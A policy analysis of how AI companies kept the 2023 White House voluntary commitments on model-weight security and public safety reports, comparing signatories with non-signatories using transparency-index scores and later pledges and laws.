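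A company may have scored zero because it did not do the work, because it did the work and kept it secret, or because the pledge barely applied to it. The researchers' notes suggest that the reason varies by company.

The pledge applied least to companies that train no large models of their own. These include Palantir and possibly Scale AI, whose flagship product was Donovan, a tool for planning military and intelligence operations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that asking such companies for stronger security around model weights made little sense, and recommend tailoring future commitments to a company's role.

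The pledge is harder to apply to companies that publish their weights. Meta let anyone download its Llama models, and Stability AI did the same with its image generators, so nobody needed to steal those weights. Ee and O’Brien pointed out that companies had agreed to release weights "only when intended" without agreeing on how to make that decision, so Meta could keep releasing its weights openly without breaking the pledge.

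The third commitment still matters for a company that releases its models openly, because the weights stay secret until the day it publishes them. If Meta found in testing that a new model was dangerous, it might hold the model back, but an earlier theft would have removed that option. Meta also accepted that the pledge applied to it. In a document for the British summit, it said that it intended to implement insider threat detection. Wang and colleagues found no evidence by the end of 2024 that it had. Of the zero scores, this one comes closest to showing that a company left work undone, but Meta could have set up the programme without announcing it.

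IBM and Nvidia both sell security services to other companies, including services related to the pledge, but neither clearly stated that it used them to protect its own models. Secrecy is the most plausible explanation, since it would be odd for IBM to sell tools for controlling privileged access and leave its own models unguarded. But this is an inference from what IBM sells, and the researchers were right not to treat it as evidence of IBM's own practices.

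Several other companies described security measures but not how they protected weights. Inflection restricted access to data and code. Cohere cited SOC 2, a general standard for auditing a company's security controls. Apple had published details of Private Cloud Compute, its system for processing users' AI requests privately. A company that takes such precautions probably protects its weights as well, since they are often among its most valuable files. The researchers found no relevant evidence for Adobe, Scale AI or Stability AI.

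Inflection's score of zero is among the harder ones to excuse. It was one of the first seven signatories and trained its own models, so the pledge clearly applied to it. It had also described its safety policies in some detail for the British government. Still, its restrictions on data and code may have covered weights in practice, and it could have earned a point with a sentence in a policy document.

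### How much secrecy is justified

Wang and colleagues accept that a company could weaken its security by disclosing too much about it. For example, if a company published the exact behaviour that triggers an alert in its insider-threat programme, a dishonest employee would know what to avoid.

But a company can disclose that a programme exists without explaining how it works. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that since at least one company met each of the three indicators, others could probably disclose more without making theft easier. Anthropic revealed very little by mentioning its insider programme, and may even have deterred some potential thieves.

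Such brief statements are also easy to make and hard to check. Wang and colleagues quote one company's claim that "we're prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models" as an example of the high-level language companies used without proof. The phrase closely follows the title of the third commitment. If more companies had published sentences like this with a little more detail, the average score would have risen, but outsiders still would not have known whether anyone could steal the weights.

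An independent audit would be a better way to tell whether a company has failed to do the security work or has done it without disclosing it. Auditors could inspect the controls in confidence and publish only whether they met an agreed standard. The White House did not provide for such audits in 2023. The lack of a known theft would not prove that a company's weights were secure, because the company may not notice that someone has copied them, and may not announce it if it does.

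Companies published much of the available evidence because a government asked for it. Microsoft's points, Meta's stated intention and Inflection's account of its access controls all come from documents written around the British summit. The White House asked companies for security measures but not for a description of them, and most of the later signatories never published one.

### Why MIT Technology Review was more positive

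In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review rated progress on this commitment "Good". Based on evidence Wang and colleagues collected five months later, it had the lowest average score of all eight commitments.

Part of the difference comes from which companies they assessed. Wang and colleagues awarded eight points in total, all to the six companies that answered Heikkilä. Those six could have earned 18 points, so their average score was 44%. The nine later signatories earned none.

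The rest of the gap comes from what each assessment counted as evidence. Heikkilä relied largely on what the companies told her, while Wang and colleagues required published statements specifically about weights. A company could truthfully tell a journalist that it had invested heavily in cybersecurity and still get no points from Wang and colleagues. The two assessments differ widely on weights, although Wang and colleagues write that their findings "largely agree" with Heikkilä's.

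Neither result shows that the pledge improved security. The "Good" rating relied on companies' own accounts, and their security may already have been good in June 2023. A company could also have scored zero for lack of published evidence even if it had greatly improved its security without disclosing it. We have no reliable baseline for this commitment because companies had published little about their weight security before the signing.

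### Security levels since 2025

By early 2025, companies had several other official documents on weight security to respond to. Wang and colleagues list the G7 code of conduct, guidance from the US AI Safety Institute on the misuse of powerful models, and an executive order on AI infrastructure that President Biden signed in January 2025. President Trump revoked that order in July.

Leading developers that tightened their security in 2025 tended to cite their own safety frameworks. Anthropic adopted a higher security standard from its Responsible Scaling Policy, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company called this step precautionary and provisional because it had not determined that the model was capable enough for the policy to require the standard. It reported more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold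 the weights. Because weights are very large files, these limits give security staff more time to notice and stop a theft. Anthropic designed the standard mainly to stop criminals and other non-state groups, so it did not promise that the weights were safe from a determined government.

Google DeepMind had revised its framework that February to recommend a level of security for each dangerous capability a model might develop. Under both frameworks, a more dangerous model needs stronger protection. The 2023 pledge instead based its standard for protecting weights on how carefully a company protected its other secrets. The pledge may have encouraged companies to think about weights separately from the rest of their security, but the more demanding standards came from the frameworks.

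## Public safety reports

In the sixth commitment, each signatory agreed to publish a report with every significant new model. The leading developers were already doing this in July 2023, so for them the commitment mostly put an existing practice in writing.

Such a promise may still matter once it becomes harder to keep. In 2023, publishing a safety report made a company look responsible and had few drawbacks. By 2025 the leading developers were competing to release models quickly, and a company whose report wasn't ready had to delay the launch or go ahead without it. If the pledge kept companies publishing when they would have preferred not to, it changed their conduct, even though it introduced no new practice.

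### Reports before the signing

Google researchers helped start the practice. In a 2019 paper, they described model cards as a way towards "responsible, transparent, and accountable practices in machine learning", according to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*.

Four of the first seven signatories published longer reports in the months before they signed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, described the dangers that testers had found and compared answers from an early version of the model with those from the launch version. In May, Google published a technical report on PaLM 2, with results on bias, toxic language and memorised training data. Anthropic published a model card for Claude 2 on 11 July, ten days before the signing. Meta's paper on Llama 2, which had a long section on safety, came out on 18 July.

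These reports were already selective. OpenAI would not disclose GPT-4's size or training data, and Google's safety results for PaLM 2 covered offensive and biased language but not weapons or hacking.

Four of the five models that the White House named as the industry frontier had a public report by the signing, including DALL-E 2, for which OpenAI had also issued one in 2022. Amazon's Titan seems to have been the exception. In October 2023, Stanford University researchers launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows Llama 2 in first place among ten models and Amazon's Titan Text in last, with 12 out of 100.

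Amazon therefore had the most room to improve, and by the end of 2024 it had done so by publishing a technical report and service cards, its version of model cards, for its Nova models. The pledge may have contributed, but so may the embarrassment of coming last, which the index's creators hoped would motivate companies. Amazon may also have been responding to business customers who wanted to know what they were buying.

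### What the companies promised to publish

In the White House text, signatories promised reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report was to include the company's safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing such as red-teaming. Companies could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose.

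The commitments' main addition was a promise to publish a report for every model in scope. Before July 2023, a company could publish a detailed report for one model and nothing for the next without breaking any promise.

The White House did not define "significant" or "public release", and it set no minimum length or deadline for the reports. A company that published its report a month after releasing the model could argue that it had done everything it promised.

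### What companies had reported by the end of 2024

The company-by-company tables in the full version of the study by Wang and colleagues show how often the 16 signatories reported each item:

| What the company had to report | Companies out of 16 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 | 100% |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 | 93.8% |
| Limitations | 12 | 75% |
| Appropriate uses | 12 | 75% |
| Societal risks | 7 | 43.8% |
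| Safety evaluations | 5 | 31.3% |
| Results of adversarial tests | 5 | 31.3% |

Together the companies earned 72 of 112 points, or 64.3%. They earned 86% of the points on the first four items, which resemble ordinary product documentation, and 35% on the three items about risk and testing.

Wang and colleagues note that the perfect score on capabilities reflects market forces. The score for inappropriate uses was high because at least seven of the 15 companies earned that point with terms of service, usage policies or licences, which they needed anyway for legal reasons. Companies reported least on risks and test results, where they had less to gain from disclosure and the pledge could have added the most.

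The scores for safety items are somewhat too low. Microsoft and Nvidia had both published safety evaluations, but got no point because the evaluations did not cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, although the White House text mentions dangerous capabilities only as an example of what evaluations might cover. Counting those two companies would raise the total for safety evaluations from five to seven. It was more reasonable to deny Amazon and Meta the point for adversarial testing, because they described their methods but not what the testers found.

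Anthropic earned all seven points. OpenAI earned five. It missed the points for limitations and appropriate uses, even though its system card for o1 discussed safety problems at length. A reader mainly interested in the dangers of a model would probably have learned more from OpenAI's reports than from those of some companies that scored as high or higher.

These scores also can't show whether a company published a report for each new model, because they cover only one flagship model per company. Google's was Gemini 1.0, from December 2023, so Google could have stopped publishing reports for newer models without lowering its score.

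### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The company called it its most capable model yet and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The pledge therefore almost certainly covered the model, whether "the current industry frontier" meant the best models of July 2023 or the best at the time of release.

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, Fortune, 9 April 2025) said that Google had reneged on its commitments, including the one to the White House. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* made the same charge and noted that the launch announcement did not contain the word "safety". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Nolan and Kahn that such failures were "particularly disappointing" in companies that had volunteered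 to produce the reports.

Google first replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no model card because this was an "experimental" release. Google used such releases to get feedback before a full launch. According to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), it published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage.

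This policy has some merit, because a trial version may change every few weeks, and a company that had to publish a full report on each one might write shorter reports or give fewer outsiders early access. But the company decides which models to call experimental. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* notes that Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only". Under Google's policy, the public could use such a model from its launch to its retirement without ever seeing a report.

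The policy also fits poorly with the purpose of the sixth commitment. In the White House text, the companies accepted that people should know what the AI systems they use can and cannot do. Regardless of how Google labeled Gemini 2.5 Pro, people were using it from March.

Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. By then it was calling the model a "preview", but *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, describes the preview as essentially the same model. If that is right, and Google tested the model before release, as it said it had, it could probably have published much the same card at launch.

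The card was six pages long. Bankston called its information on safety evaluations "meager", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. A Google spokesperson said any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a more detailed technical report once the final version was available. On 28 April Google updated the card to mention external testers but did not name them.

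The dispute continued into late August, when 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises over the model, mainly those made at the Seoul summit in 2024. The Seoul commitments went further than the White House ones on this point, because companies agreed there to explain what part outsiders, including governments, played in assessing risks. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

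Google also told TIME that the model's outside testers included the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google gave the model to the British government's AI Security Institute only after releasing it, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, which cites TIME's report. Nolan and Kahn had asked Google in April whether the institute had evaluated the model, but Google did not answer.

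### OpenAI's release without a report

OpenAI also had lapses that spring. It released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, weeks before publishing the system card. Then on 14 April 2025 it launched the GPT-4.1 family without a system card. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

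OpenAI has a better case under the pledge than Google. GPT-4.1 outperformed some of OpenAI's other models on certain tests, especially in programming, but OpenAI did not present it as the most powerful model available. The pledge therefore covered GPT-4.1 only if "frontier" in the July text means the frontier as it stood in July 2023.

Some results came out later, when GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT and VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported its scores on several safety tests. It scored 0.96 on resisting jailbreaks written by people, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, where it did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A software company deciding in April whether to build a product on GPT-4.1 would have wanted these two scores and an explanation of why they differed so much, and the scope clause did not prevent OpenAI from publishing this information.

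Google and OpenAI relied on different limits in the same promise. In effect, Google argued that its model was not yet fully released, and OpenAI argued that its model was not advanced enough for the promise to apply. Neither company said the pledge had lapsed when President Biden left office.

Meta's problem was quality. It did publish a report on Llama 4 that spring, but critics found it short and lacking in detail.

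### Did the pledge keep companies publishing?

The lapses show that the pledge was not enough to make companies publish on time when they were in a hurry. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first was stronger than it used to be. The Trump administration had also promised lighter regulation, so a company that published late had little to fear from the government.

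The pledge may still have had a weaker effect. Without it, Google might have waited longer or said less. Critics could quote a specific sentence that Google had agreed to, and Google responded by denying that it had broken its commitment. It published its model card a week after Nolan and Kahn's article, and mentioned external testers after complaints that the card had left them out.

I don't think the dates establish this. Google had already said on 2 April that a report was coming, and it published the card once it had stopped calling the model experimental, as its own policy required. The 2023 pledge was also only one of the promises critics cited. Google had made similar ones under the G7 code of conduct and at Seoul.

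Industry custom probably did as much as any of these promises to get companies to publish safety reports. TechCrunch could criticise the GPT-4.1 launch just by noting that such reports were fairly standard among AI developers. They had become standard partly because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta published them before July 2023. A company that stopped would have looked worse than its rivals even if nobody had signed the commitments.

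The pledge may also have kept some company from skipping a report, but outsiders would have seen only a report published as usual. The public cases are the ones where any such pressure failed or worked slowly, so they may understate the pledge's effect.

Bankston concluded that if companies could not keep even these basic promises, lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements that companies could not avoid.

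### How complete the reports are now

The Stanford index is the best available measure of disclosure over time, but its method has changed with each edition:

| Edition | Companies | Average out of 100 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same criteria, but companies could submit their own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | New and stricter criteria |

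The rise to 58, which *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reported, came within a year of the signing. Some of it reflects companies helping the researchers fill in the answers, so it can't all be credited to the pledge. The later fall is also hard to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) both describe it as a deterioration. However, Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers made several criteria stricter, so a company that disclosed as much as in 2024 could have lost points. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time.

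The index also covers much that the companies never promised to the White House, so a low score is not evidence of a broken pledge. In 2025, for example, the companies were most secretive about training data and computing power, which the sixth commitment does not mention.

The 2025 edition allows a rough comparison between signatories and other companies. Six of the 13 companies had signed the commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and OpenAI. All of these except Anthropic prepared their own transparency reports for the researchers, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Of the seven other companies, only AI21 Labs and Writer did. xAI and Midjourney, which had the lowest scores at 14 points each, had never signed.

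This fits the idea that signing made companies more open, but companies comfortable with disclosure may also have been more willing to sign. Scores varied widely among signatories, with IBM at 95 and Meta falling from 60 to 31. The pledge doesn't explain that gap, since both companies had signed it.

Some of the gaps from early 2025 persisted in newer reports. When Google published its model card for Gemini 3, a discussion in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter included the complaint that Google still had not named its outside testers. Timing is clearer in California, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish a report no later than the day they release a new frontier model.

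## Companies that started behind

The leading developers were already doing much of what they promised in July 2023, so the commitments could not change their practices much. Companies with less safety work in place had more to add. If the commitments helped them catch up, the effect should be easiest to find at Amazon, Meta, Apple and the companies that signed in September 2023.

### Scores by round

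The companies that signed first were well ahead at the end of 2024, according to the indicator scores of Wang and colleagues:

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Apple, signed in July 2024 | 1 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Signatories outside the Forum | 10 | 40.7% |

The September average of 44.6% seems slightly too high. The eight scores that Wang and colleagues list for that group add up to 103 out of 240 points, or 42.9%, and the higher average would require 107. Three of the four extra points may be the ones they gave Palantir for weight security in one table but left out elsewhere. The gap between the two rounds is about 25 percentage points with either average.

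The table groups the companies by when they signed and by whether they belong to the Forum, but the two groupings are nearly the same because the Forum's six members are all the July signatories except Inflection. The scores therefore can't separate the effect of signing early from the effect of joining the Forum, or either of these from the effect of being a large AI developer.

Inflection is the only company that helps separate the effect of signing early from that of joining the Forum. It signed with the leaders, never joined the Forum and scored 36.7%, the same as Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI, which signed two months later. Signing early was evidently not enough to produce a high score. Inflection is an unusual case, though, because Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024. When the news service MLex asked the original signatories that autumn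 what they had done, only Inflection gave no details (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*). Its new chief executive said only in general terms that the company was still working on safety evaluations and red-teaming.

Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group did better because its business already fitted the commitments. Meta (2023) supports this explanation, since the company wrote in this policy for the British AI safety summit that leading AI companies had given input on the commitments, and companies that help write a list of good practices will probably include many of their own.

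### The first comparable snapshot

A company with a low score at the end of 2024 may still have improved since the summer of 2023. To find out, we need to know where it started. Nobody applied the 30 criteria to these companies that summer, so we have to reconstruct their starting positions from other documents.

The policies companies wrote for the British summit are the most useful of these. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published theirs on 27 October 2023, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Inflection's policy also appears in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Each company described its work in the same nine areas. Six closely match White House commitments: red-teaming, information sharing, weight security, reports of flaws, labels for AI-made content and research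 on risks. The other three cover how safeguards should grow with a model's abilities, how companies watch for misuse, and how they control training data.

These policies came three months after the signing, so they are not a true baseline. The companies also described their own practices, sometimes without separating what they did from what they planned. But they answered the same questions at the same time, so their answers are easier to compare than scattered blog posts.

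In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the six policies against 42 practices that the British government recommended. For each practice, a company got two points if it met the recommendation, one if it might have and none if it failed. The results are below, next to the later scores for the White House commitments.

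| Company | British recommendations, October 2023 | White House commitments, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 80.0% |
| Google DeepMind (Google in 2024) | 75% | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 73.3% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 83.3% |
| Amazon | 58% | 66.7% |
| Meta | 48% | 66.7% |

On average, Amazon and Meta were about 24 percentage points behind the other four companies in October 2023 and about 12 points behind at the end of 2024. Some of the narrowing probably comes from the fact that the two sets of scores are based on different lists of measures. Meta lost points in 2023 mainly on weight security and on preventing misuse. Both are harder for a company that lets anyone download its models, and the White House commitments don't include monitoring misuse at all.

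The order of the companies is more reliable than the size of the gap. Amazon and Meta were behind the other four soon after signing, and they were still behind 14 months later.

### Amazon

A week after the signing, Amazon wrote that the commitments were "consistent with our approach" to developing its generative AI. It said it tested its products for accuracy, fairness, toxic content and privacy, but did not mention red-teaming, weapons or watermarks. The earlier work Amazon could cite was mostly on bias. In 2019, for example, Amazon and the National Science Foundation jointly funded a $20 million research programme on fairness.

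Amazon gave a fuller account that October in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its policy for the British summit. Its staff and outside vendors were red-teaming the Titan models, and it had concluded that Titan added no safety risk beyond that already posed by a malicious person with internet access. It was encouraging people to report flaws in its AI products through its existing security channels. It had service cards for other AI services but was still preparing one for Titan.

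The policy shows that Amazon was red-teaming within three months of the signing, but not whether it had started before. It also gives some context for Amazon's low score for weight security. Amazon wrote that its security controls protected Titan's weights, and that it used monitoring tools and a team of former law enforcement officers against insider threats. Wang and colleagues scored Amazon on its later Nova models.

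The policy is most informative on watermarks, where the case that the commitments had an effect was already strongest. Amazon cited the White House commitments for the view that models producing images or sound pose "particularly acute risks". It said it was "actively exploring" ways to identify such content, including watermarks and "watermark detection APIs", a phrase close to the White House's "tools or APIs". Amazon launched its watermarked image generator a month later, so it cited the pledge before it had a finished product to promote. This makes its later explanation more believable. But the product must have been well advanced when Amazon wrote the policy, so "exploring" probably understates how much it had already decided.

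Amazon took several other steps within 18 months of signing:

- In late 2023 Amazon promised $5 million in computing credits to the new US AI Safety Institute, and noted in the same announcement that it had endorsed the commitments.
- In May 2024 it joined the Frontier Model Forum without citing the commitments, although Microsoft had counted the Forum's launch as progress on its own.
- By November 2024 it had helped to host workshops on biological threats and on testing by third parties, as it told Miller.
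- In December 2024 it published a technical report and service cards for Nova.

On the first anniversary of the signing, Amazon wrote that the commitments "build on Amazon's approach to responsible AI development". Its example of putting its various commitments into practice was again the watermark. Amazon's public statements support this one fairly specific effect, but otherwise Amazon describes itself as already on the right path.

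Amazon's scores for openness suggest that it had a long way to go. On Stanford's transparency index, it rose from 12 points in October 2023 to 41 in May 2024, then received 39 under stricter criteria in 2025. On the part of the index that covers risks, which is closest to the commitments, it rose from 0% to 43% of the available points over the same first seven months. That is a large improvement soon after signing, but one company outside the commitments, discussed below, improved even more overall.

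### Meta

Meta said more explicitly than Amazon that the commitments described its existing work. In its policy for the British summit, Meta said four times, in the same words, that it had joined because the commitments reflected "the things that we have been building into our products for years".

Some of the record supports this. Axios' *Meta to AI skeptics* (2023) reports that Meta published explainers on how its recommendation systems work three weeks before the signing. Meta already had 22 system cards when it added two for generative AI that autumn. It had also tested whether Llama 2, released three days before the signing, could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and called the findings "marginal". When it released Llama 3 in 2024, Meta again listed weapons and cyberattacks among the risks it had tested. For these risks, the tests it described after signing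 were similar in scope to the earlier ones.

Elsewhere in the policy, Meta made promises without describing any practice. It wrote that it "will have in place" a strong programme to detect insider threats to its unreleased frontier models, which repeats the White House text almost word for word. It also said its computing environments already had "a variety of insider threat detection programs". Because Meta answered a question about its practices by restating its pledge, readers cannot tell whether it already had most of what it was promising or had general security that did not yet cover weights in the way the White House wanted.

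The clearest new action that Meta linked to the commitments came in December 2023. *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023) announced the release of free tests that developers can use to measure how often a language model suggests insecure code and how readily it helps with a cyberattack. Meta hoped the tests would "help address risks outlined in the White House commitments". In the same announcement, Meta released Llama Guard, a model that filters a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but traced this to its own guide for Llama 2 users. Because Meta cited the commitments for only one of the two releases, the reference looks less like a routine compliment to the White House.

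Meta kept developing the tests. It used them on Llama 3 and had reached a third version by November 2024. The commitments asked companies to test their own models but didn't ask them to publish tests for others to use. Meta had a commercial reason to do so, because developers had downloaded Llama models more than 100 million times and Meta wanted them to trust the models. The commitments may have helped Meta choose which risks to start with, but it probably would have released some safety tools for Llama anyway.

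Meta appears to have moved backwards in at least one area. In October 2023 it told the British government that it continued to invest in its Responsible AI team. In September 2024 David Evan Harris, who had worked on that team and on another that dealt with election interference, told a Senate committee, "Today, those teams do not exist" (as Miller reported). Meta may have given their work to other teams, and Harris was a critic who thought voluntary self-regulation was "a myth". But the seventh commitment included a promise to empower trust and safety teams, and Wang and colleagues gave Meta no point for it.

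### Apple and the September group

Apple's score of 13.3% is four points out of 30. Every signatory earned two of these points, for reporting its model's capabilities and for belonging to the government's AI safety consortium. Apple was the only signatory that did not report inappropriate uses of its model.

Apple had signed only five months before the scoring, shortly after it unveiled Apple Intelligence, its first large set of generative AI features. Its score is therefore closer to a baseline than to a measure of the commitments' effect. Scoring Apple on the same 30 criteria at the start of 2026, 18 months after it signed, would give much better evidence of whether the commitments changed what it did.

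Cohere has one of the better-documented starting points among the September signatories, because Stanford CRFM scored it in October 2023, a month after it signed. It earned 29% of the points on risks and 20% on measures to reduce them, which can serve roughly as a baseline. The researchers asked for new answers for the 2024 edition, but Cohere and Inflection declined to take part. The White House commitments didn't require either company to answer, but refusing removed one of the few ways to show improvement.

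Cohere later signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and in September 2024 it joined Adobe, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in a pledge to combat sexual images made without consent. It has also published a safety framework, which is listed in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Companies had agreed at Seoul to publish such frameworks, so the Seoul commitments explain Cohere's framework more directly than the White House commitments do.

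IBM scored highest in the September group, with 53.3%. Its score on Stanford's transparency index rose from below 65 in May 2024 to 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history. It was the only company to disclose which licensed data it had used, and it estimated the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million.

The White House commitments probably don't explain this rise. IBM prepared its answers in May and June 2025, about 20 months after signing, and the White House had never asked for much of what it disclosed, such as training data, computing power and cost. IBM sells AI mainly to other businesses, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies selling to businesses were consistently more open than those selling to consumers.

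Stability AI is the only September signatory that Stanford scored in both October 2023 and May 2024. It improved in six of the 13 main areas and got worse in two. Its scores for risks and measures to reduce them, the areas closest to the commitments, did not change. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers assessed a different model each time. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that Stability AI also made significant changes to its model cards during the assessment. The index was therefore a more immediate reason for those changes than a pledge from the previous autumn.

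### A similar company that never signed

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that sells language models to businesses, offers a rough comparison for Amazon's improvement because it never signed the White House commitments. In October 2023 it scored 25 on the index, and both companies were near the bottom. Seven months later AI21 Labs had improved in all 13 main areas and was among the top three companies, while Amazon had improved in nine and was still in the bottom two.

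Much of this improvement came from the index itself, because companies supplied their own answers for the 2024 edition and then discussed them with the researchers for weeks. AI21 Labs earned about half its points for information it first published during this process, including its first card for a model already on the market. Amazon went through the same process, so its higher score isn't good evidence that the commitments made it more open.

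On risks alone, Amazon gained 43 percentage points and AI21 Labs gained 29. We would expect a difference like this if the commitments had focused Amazon's attention on safety. But Amazon started from zero, where the easiest points were still available, and a comparison of two companies can't rule out other explanations.

By 2025 the index covered six signatories and seven companies that had never signed. Two of its areas are close to the commitments. One covers how companies describe and test for risks, and the other covers what they do after release, such as running bug bounties, reporting incidents and co-operating with governments.

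| Company | Signed in 2023? | Risks | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 60% | 71% |
| Anthropic | Yes | 60% | 57% |
| Amazon | Yes | 40% | 57% |
| Google | Yes | 20% | 43% |
| Meta | Yes | 20% | 29% |
| AI21 Labs | No | 60% | 71% |
| Writer | No | 40% | 86% |
| DeepSeek | No | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral | No | 0% | 43% |
| Alibaba, Midjourney, xAI | No | 0% each | 0% each |

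The signatories averaged 50% on risks and 60% on monitoring, while the other companies averaged 17% and 29%. The gaps shrink when we compare companies with similar customers. The index classes four of the 13 companies as focused on business customers: IBM and Amazon, which signed, and AI21 Labs and Writer, which did not. Each pair earned 11 of 14 points on monitoring. On risks, the two signatories earned seven of ten points and the other two companies earned five.

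With only two companies on each side, one more or one fewer disclosure would noticeably change the result. Still, a company's openness seems to depend at least as much on what kind of customers it has as on whether it signed the commitments.

### xAI and Mistral

Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral are the obvious comparisons for the leading signatories, because both build large general-purpose models and neither signed in 2023. Neither had released a model when the first companies signed, so we can't compare their practices before and after. We can see only whether they later adopted what the signatories had promised.

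At the British summit in November 2023, Mistral joined all seven July signatories in agreeing that governments could test their next models before and after release, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. The following May, both Mistral and xAI signed the Seoul commitments. Rama (2024) reported that these included red-teaming, watermarking, outside testing and protection against insider threats, which are also in the White House text. Only nine of the 16 Seoul signatories had made the White House commitments.

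xAI and Mistral have since kept up with the signatories in some ways but not others. xAI published a risk management framework, as did Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and the American start-up Magic, none of which had signed in 2023. In May 2026 xAI agreed to government testing on the same day as Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But in the 2025 index it scored zero for disclosing risks and for monitoring after release. Mistral also scored zero on risks, though it matched Google and beat Meta on monitoring. Both companies seem to have been more willing to sign international promises than to publish their own test results.

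This does not show that the White House commitments made the signatories more open. xAI and Mistral are much younger than Google or Amazon and have fewer staff to write reports. Mistral is also subject mainly to European law. The remaining companies outside the commitments include two Chinese developers and a maker of image generators, and they differ from one another at least as much as they differ from the signatories. The White House also chose which companies to approach, so not every company that did not sign had refused.

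Even a well-matched comparison group would have stopped being useful by May 2024, ten months after the first signing, when many of its members made similar promises at Seoul. The UK government described the Seoul commitments as building on existing ones, including the American commitments of 2023. If the White House text helped shape what xAI promised at Seoul, xAI's framework is partly an effect of the White House commitments. But in a comparison between signatories and other companies, that framework would count as evidence that the White House commitments made no difference.

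## Later pledges and laws built on the 2023 text

The commitments may have supplied content for later rules, even where they changed little at the companies that signed. Transformer reported that Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president of public policy, argued in 2024 that they had served as "a foundation for a lot of the work here with policy makers" and with governments abroad. Several people Transformer spoke to added that pledges are quicker and more flexible than legislation, and let policymakers see a prototype of a rule before writing one.

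Amazon stood to benefit from this argument, since a company can more easily comply with rules based on a text it has already accepted. But the argument is easier to check than most claims about the commitments, because drafters who borrow from a text often keep some of its wording.

Critics feared that the pledges would replace laws. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Transformer that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth". Courtney Radsch, writing for the think tank Brookings (2024), called the lack of legislation from Congress "appalling" and said large technology companies could not be expected to regulate themselves.

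### Where the wording reappeared

Five of the 2023 promises can be followed through the main documents that came after them:

| 2023 promise | Executive order, October 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | California's SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team models | Report results to the government | Yes | Yes | Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Protect weights | Report protections to the government | Yes | Yes | Publish the general approach |
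| Reward reports of flaws | No | Suggested | Yes | No |
| Mark AI-made content | Federal guidance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish reports on models | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 turned part of the first commitment into a legal duty by requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government their red-teaming results. Until official testing guidance existed, these included results from any tests on biological weapons, hacking, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. All four subjects were on the White House's July list, but the order left out the fifth, bias.

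When the White House announced the order, it said the order built on earlier work, including the voluntary commitments from 15 companies. The order also directed officials to encourage allies to support "voluntary commitments similar to those that United States companies have made".

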